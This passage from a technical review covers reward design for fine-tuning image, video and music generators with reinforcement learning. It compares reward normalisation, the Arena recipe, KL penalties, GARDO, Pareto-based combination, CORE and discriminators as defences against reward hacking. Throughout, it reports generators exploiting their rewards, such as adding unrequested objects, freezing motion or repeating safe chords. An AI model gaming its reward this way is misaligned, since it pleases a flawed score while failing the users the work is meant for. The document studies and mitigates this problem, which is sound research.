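| D | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.41 | −1.97 |

The preference scores are spread about 14 times as widely as the faithfulness scores, so they alone determine the order of the plain sums. Training then reinforces picture A most, although it omits the most details, and moves the generator away from picture C, which contains them all. For the last column, we subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation before adding the rewards. Picture B, which scores well on both rewards, now comes first, and picture C has a positive score.

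Multiplying faithfulness by 14 would have the same effect on this group. But the spread of each reward differs between prompts and changes during training, so a fixed weight soon stops being right.

Normalising only the total also hides how many rewards an output satisfied. Suppose a group has two outputs scored on two pass-or-fail checks, and one output fails both. The totals are 0 and 1 if the other output passes one check, and 0 and 2 if it passes both, but the advantages are −1 and 1 in either case. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding, so the better output gets 1 for passing one check and 2 for passing both. It then rescales the sums over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Multi-GRPO, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, also normalises rewards separately when training image generators.

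Normalising rewards separately can still amplify tiny differences within a group. Ban and colleagues reduce this risk by using the mean and standard deviation of a whole batch of 1,152 pictures instead of the 24 generated for one prompt.

### The Arena recipe

Ban and colleagues developed their recipe at Arena, the public comparison site. It uses DiffusionNFT for training and works as follows:

1. A preference model scores each picture's overall appeal. The team tried both its own Arena reward model and the public PickScore.
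2. Gemini 3 Pro turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions about what the picture should contain, 18 on average. Qwen3.6-27B answers them, and the share of "yes" answers is the faithfulness reward. If a picture has no cassettes, it automatically fails any further question about the cassettes.
3. Another set of questions checks for unwanted additions, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background. This constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, which make up about 31% of the 10,000 training prompts. A prompt such as "cat in red moccasins" leaves the rest of the picture open, so additions are welcome.
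4. The program normalises each reward over the batch and adds them with equal weights. Training on this sum produces the first model.
5. The researchers examine 205 of the first model's failures and write detectors for two recurring ones, the garbled text and the drift towards photorealism mentioned earlier. They then train a second model with these detectors.
6. They average the two models' LoRA weights, the small add-on matrices that training changed.

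Gemini 3.1 Pro labels each prompt as strict or not. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves, and their labels matched Gemini's on 89.5% of them. They judged 20 of the 120 prompts that Gemini had labelled strict to be more open.

A detector can only cancel a positive preference score:

adjusted score = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalised preference score, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A picture with garbled text and a score of 1.5 drops to 0, while one with a score of −0.8 stays at −0.8. A clean picture gets no bonus, because a bonus would let the generator earn reward just by satisfying the detector, perhaps by leaving out lettering. When the researchers added the detectors' verdicts to the reward instead, the win rate over the base model was 0.526, compared with 0.635 for the veto. With PickScore as the preference model, the gap was wider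 (0.419 against 0.571).

### Win rates on FLUX.2-dev

Two judge models compared each trained version of FLUX.2-dev with the base model on 1,000 prompts. The earlier multi-reward recipe used PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP scores, while every other version with a preference reward used the Arena reward model:

| Training | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier multi-reward recipe | 0.290 | 0.396 |
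| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraints (first model) | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| The same with detectors (second model) | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| Average of the two models | 0.660 | 0.572 |

Preference and faithfulness rewards work much better together than separately. Training on preference alone made pictures less faithful to their prompts, and training on faithfulness alone washed out detail. With both rewards, however, the generator sometimes added objects to make the requested ones easier to recognise. When one prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

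The constraint reward targets such additions. It raised the win rate by five percentage points with Gemini as the judge, but by less than half a point with GPT-5.4. When the researchers applied the reward to every prompt, the win rate was 0.605 with Gemini as the judge, and some backgrounds became flat white.

The earlier recipe, released with DiffusionNFT, used more rewards but had a much lower win rate. Some of its stages added checks for objects and lettering. Its three main scores probably miss many of the same flaws, because PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP. The recipe was also developed for a different generator, which may partly explain its poor result.

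The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but they changed which comparisons the generator won. The first model clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts and the second on 234, with only 92 in common. This helps explain why averaging the two models worked. Averaging them gave 0.660, while averaging two checkpoints from the second model's training run gave 0.644, but the 95% intervals overlap.

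### How well the gains hold up

Ban and colleagues trained each version only once. Their confidence intervals, about 2.5 points either way, account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. Differences of one or two points in the table could be due to chance, but the gap between the combined rewards and either reward alone is much harder to explain by chance.

They also chose the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts on which they report results. If the five were equally good and their errors independent, this choice would inflate a win rate by about 1.5 points. A fairer test used 791 prompts from another benchmark that were not used to choose the checkpoint. The averaged model won 60.1% of comparisons there. The first model won 56.3%, but the model using preference and faithfulness rewards without constraints won 55.6%, so the constraint reward's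 advantage almost disappeared.

In this experiment, Gemini models filtered the training prompts, wrote the questions, expanded the test prompts and acted as the main judge, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's preferences. The lower win rates with GPT-5.4 as judge fit this explanation.

Live votes on Arena are better evidence because people cast them without knowing which model made each picture. FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating rose from 1133 to 1190 with the first model and to 1202 with the averaged one. The averaged model's lead of 69 points over the base model, with a margin of error of about 19 points, corresponds to a win rate of about 60%. Averaging added 12 points, which is too few to count as a clear gain.

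Arena users also supplied the reward model's training votes and the training prompts. The rating therefore shows that the generator suits these voters, whose tastes may differ from other people's. However, the gain doesn't depend entirely on Arena's votes. When PickScore replaced the Arena reward model, the averaged generator won 62.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 62.3% judged by GPT-5.4.

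The second generator, Ideogram-4, was already the highest-rated open model on the site, and its rating rose from 1204 to 1224. This gain has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true improvement could be as small as 6 points, which is a win rate of 51%. Training also tended to damage the model's lettering, so the team had to add a reward for lettering. The two judges disagreed about whether training on preference and faithfulness alone had helped. The win rate was 40.1% when Gemini judged and 57.9% when GPT-5.4 did.

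### What other defences assume

Other defences limit how far the generator can move, or change the reward itself. Each relies on an assumption that may fail:

| Defence | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | An independent judge can tell when quality peaks |
| KL penalty on every output | Good outputs lie close to the base model's |
| KL penalty on suspicious outputs only | Other reward models make different mistakes |
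| Pareto-guided combination | A sample of pictures shows how well a prompt can score |
| Reward model updated during training | Real examples set a suitable standard of quality |
| Discriminator | Good outputs resemble real ones |
| Reward over a set of outputs | The reference set has the right content and variety |

Early stopping is the least resource-intensive way to limit reward exploitation, and choosing the best of five checkpoints is a form of it. Ba and colleagues point out that it halts training before the collapse without removing the cause, so it forgoes any improvement that needed longer training.

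### The price of a KL penalty

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, measured what a KL penalty costs. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval object check for 2,000 steps and kept HPSv3 out of training as a test of quality:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
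| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The ordinary penalty protected quality and variety but slowed learning. With longer training, Flow-GRPO reached 95% on this benchmark despite its penalty. The penalty can also limit a generator's ability to learn new skills. After training on one to nine objects, a generator with a strong penalty drew ten objects correctly 9% of the time, compared with 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO.

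GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose reward looks least trustworthy. It compares a picture's win rate within the batch under the training reward with its average win rate under two other models, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. If a picture beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 25% on average under the other two, the difference of 0.70 marks it as suspicious. To preserve variety, GARDO also multiplies a picture's advantage by its distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, but only when the advantage is positive, so that bad pictures aren't rewarded for being unusual.

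The method also replaces the reference model with the current generator from time to time. This keeps the penalty from blocking progress, but nothing then limits the total drift from the original model. GARDO's HPSv3 score was still slightly below the original model's, and He and colleagues report automatic scores, so it is unclear whether people would see an improvement.

### Combining rewards without fixed weights

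Ba and colleagues avoid fixed weights by using Pareto dominance. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Suppose picture P scores 0.9 for text match and 0.6 for appeal, Q scores 0.7 and 0.8, and R scores 0.6 and 0.5. P and Q both dominate R, but neither dominates the other, so P and Q form the Pareto frontier.

Before training, the method generates 50 pictures per prompt and finds their frontier. Training then moves the scores of dominated pictures towards the frontier using optimal transport, which here matches the two sets of scores so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. Because the distance is squared, the push weakens as a picture's scores approach the best found for its prompt. This addresses the concern that training keeps raising scores after the pictures have stopped improving.

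GPT-4o also checks the pictures for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the method drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the experiments, this left two of the four rewards, ICT and HP, which were also the best at predicting human choices. The generator then continued training on these two, using better pictures from the current batch as targets.

In the final test, 48.0% of the new method's pictures beat the base model's on both ICT and HP, compared with 36.2% for training on HP alone and at most 29.5% for ordinary weighted sums of all four rewards. This comparison favours the new method because it finished training on exactly the two rewards tested, while the weighted sums also included the other two.

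The human results are more convincing. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's images to the base model's in 76% of comparisons, and to those from a weighted sum in 80%. The figure was 61% against training on HP alone, so a single good reward may provide much of the benefit.

### Updating the reward model with the generator

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed reward model can quickly become unreliable. They trained a small video generator with a reward model that scores compressed, noisy video without decoding it into pixels. Over 1,000 training steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. Halfway through, the reward model scored generated videos well above real ones.

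CORE retrains the reward model's scoring layers ten times for every update of the generator. These layers learn to score good real videos above both the generator's latest output and poor real videos. Without the poor real videos, the reward model could rely on irrelevant traces of the generator to separate real from generated video. The generator's reward loss falls to zero once its video scores as high as a real one for the same prompt. Two other loss terms keep its output close to real video.

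Fresh training data alone did not prevent reward hacking. Without these restraints, training against a continually updated reward model first led to videos with more motion, then to nearly static ones. CORE remained stable at the checkpoint tested and raised the total score on VBench, an automatic video benchmark, from 83.96 to 84.92.

The size of CORE's improvement is uncertain. The main results give an average of 84.1 on six quality measures, compared with 81.4 for the base model, but an appendix lists two runs of the full method at the same training step with averages of 81.0 and 81.4. Subjects also became less consistent from frame to frame. The experiments used one model with 1.3 billion parameters and no human judges, so they show the problem more convincingly than they show that CORE solves it.

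### A discriminator for live music

Live accompaniment offers a simple example of a generator exploiting a reward. The model has to choose chords while a musician plays, without knowing the next notes. If the reward measures only how well the chords fit the melody, the model learns to repeat a few safe ones. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated chord sequences from those in real songs. The extra reward is

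R = −log(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the sequence is real. If D is 0.1, the reward is 0.11, and if D is 0.9, it is 2.30. A discriminator that learns too quickly would reject everything and give the generator no useful signal. After a short warm-up, it therefore trains only when its average reward to the generator exceeds 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63.

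| Training | Melody notes that fit the chord | Variety of chord sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 36.8% | 29.5 |
| Rewards without the discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 |
| Rewards with the discriminator | 49.7% | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 72.7% | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without making the chords fit less well, and the gain in variety was consistent across three random seeds. Both reward-trained versions had a KL penalty, but at a weight of only 0.001 it did not prevent the repetition on its own.

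Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it higher than an earlier model, ReaLchords, for speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. But ReaLchords was trained on less varied data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect.

The discriminator still had to be combined with simple rules. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalties for invalid output, silence, early stopping and repetition, the model produced sequences that broke the chord format. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed most of these errors. Doubling the discriminator's weight made the chords fit the melody less well. The method hasn't been shown to work on recorded sound, where resembling the training data could mean reproducing its noise.

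### Scoring a picture by its effect on the set

A reward that scores each picture separately can't detect that a generator keeps making the same one. Two papers from October 2026 score each picture by how it changes a measure of the whole set of generated pictures. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) uses the Fréchet distance between generated and real pictures. A picture's reward is positive if generating slightly more pictures like it would reduce that distance.

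For a single image feature, the reward is

r = −2(m_g − m_r)·u − (1 − s_r/s_g)·(u² − s_g²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the feature, the subscripts g and r denote generated and real images, and u is the picture's value minus m_g. Suppose real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while generated ones have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical generated picture, with a value of 0.5, gets −0.25. One with a value of −0.5 gets 1.75, because it adds variety and brings the mean closer to that of real images. A picture with a value of 1.5 adds just as much variety but moves the mean further from that of real images, so it gets −0.25.

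The formula can also favour very strange pictures. In this example, a value of −4.5 earns a reward of 29.75, although hardly any real image would have that value. The reward for extreme values shrinks as the generated set becomes more varied, but until then the set-level reward must be combined with a reward for the quality of each picture.

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds terms computed over sets of outputs to an ordinary task reward. These terms can measure distance from the base model's outputs or variety among the new ones. In text-to-image experiments, this method matched the highest reward achieved with a KL penalty and increased variety by up to 29%, with no more drift from the base model. This suggests that some of the variety lost under a KL penalty is avoidable. But staying close to the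 base model's range of outputs also preserves its faults, so these terms can't replace a reward for quality.
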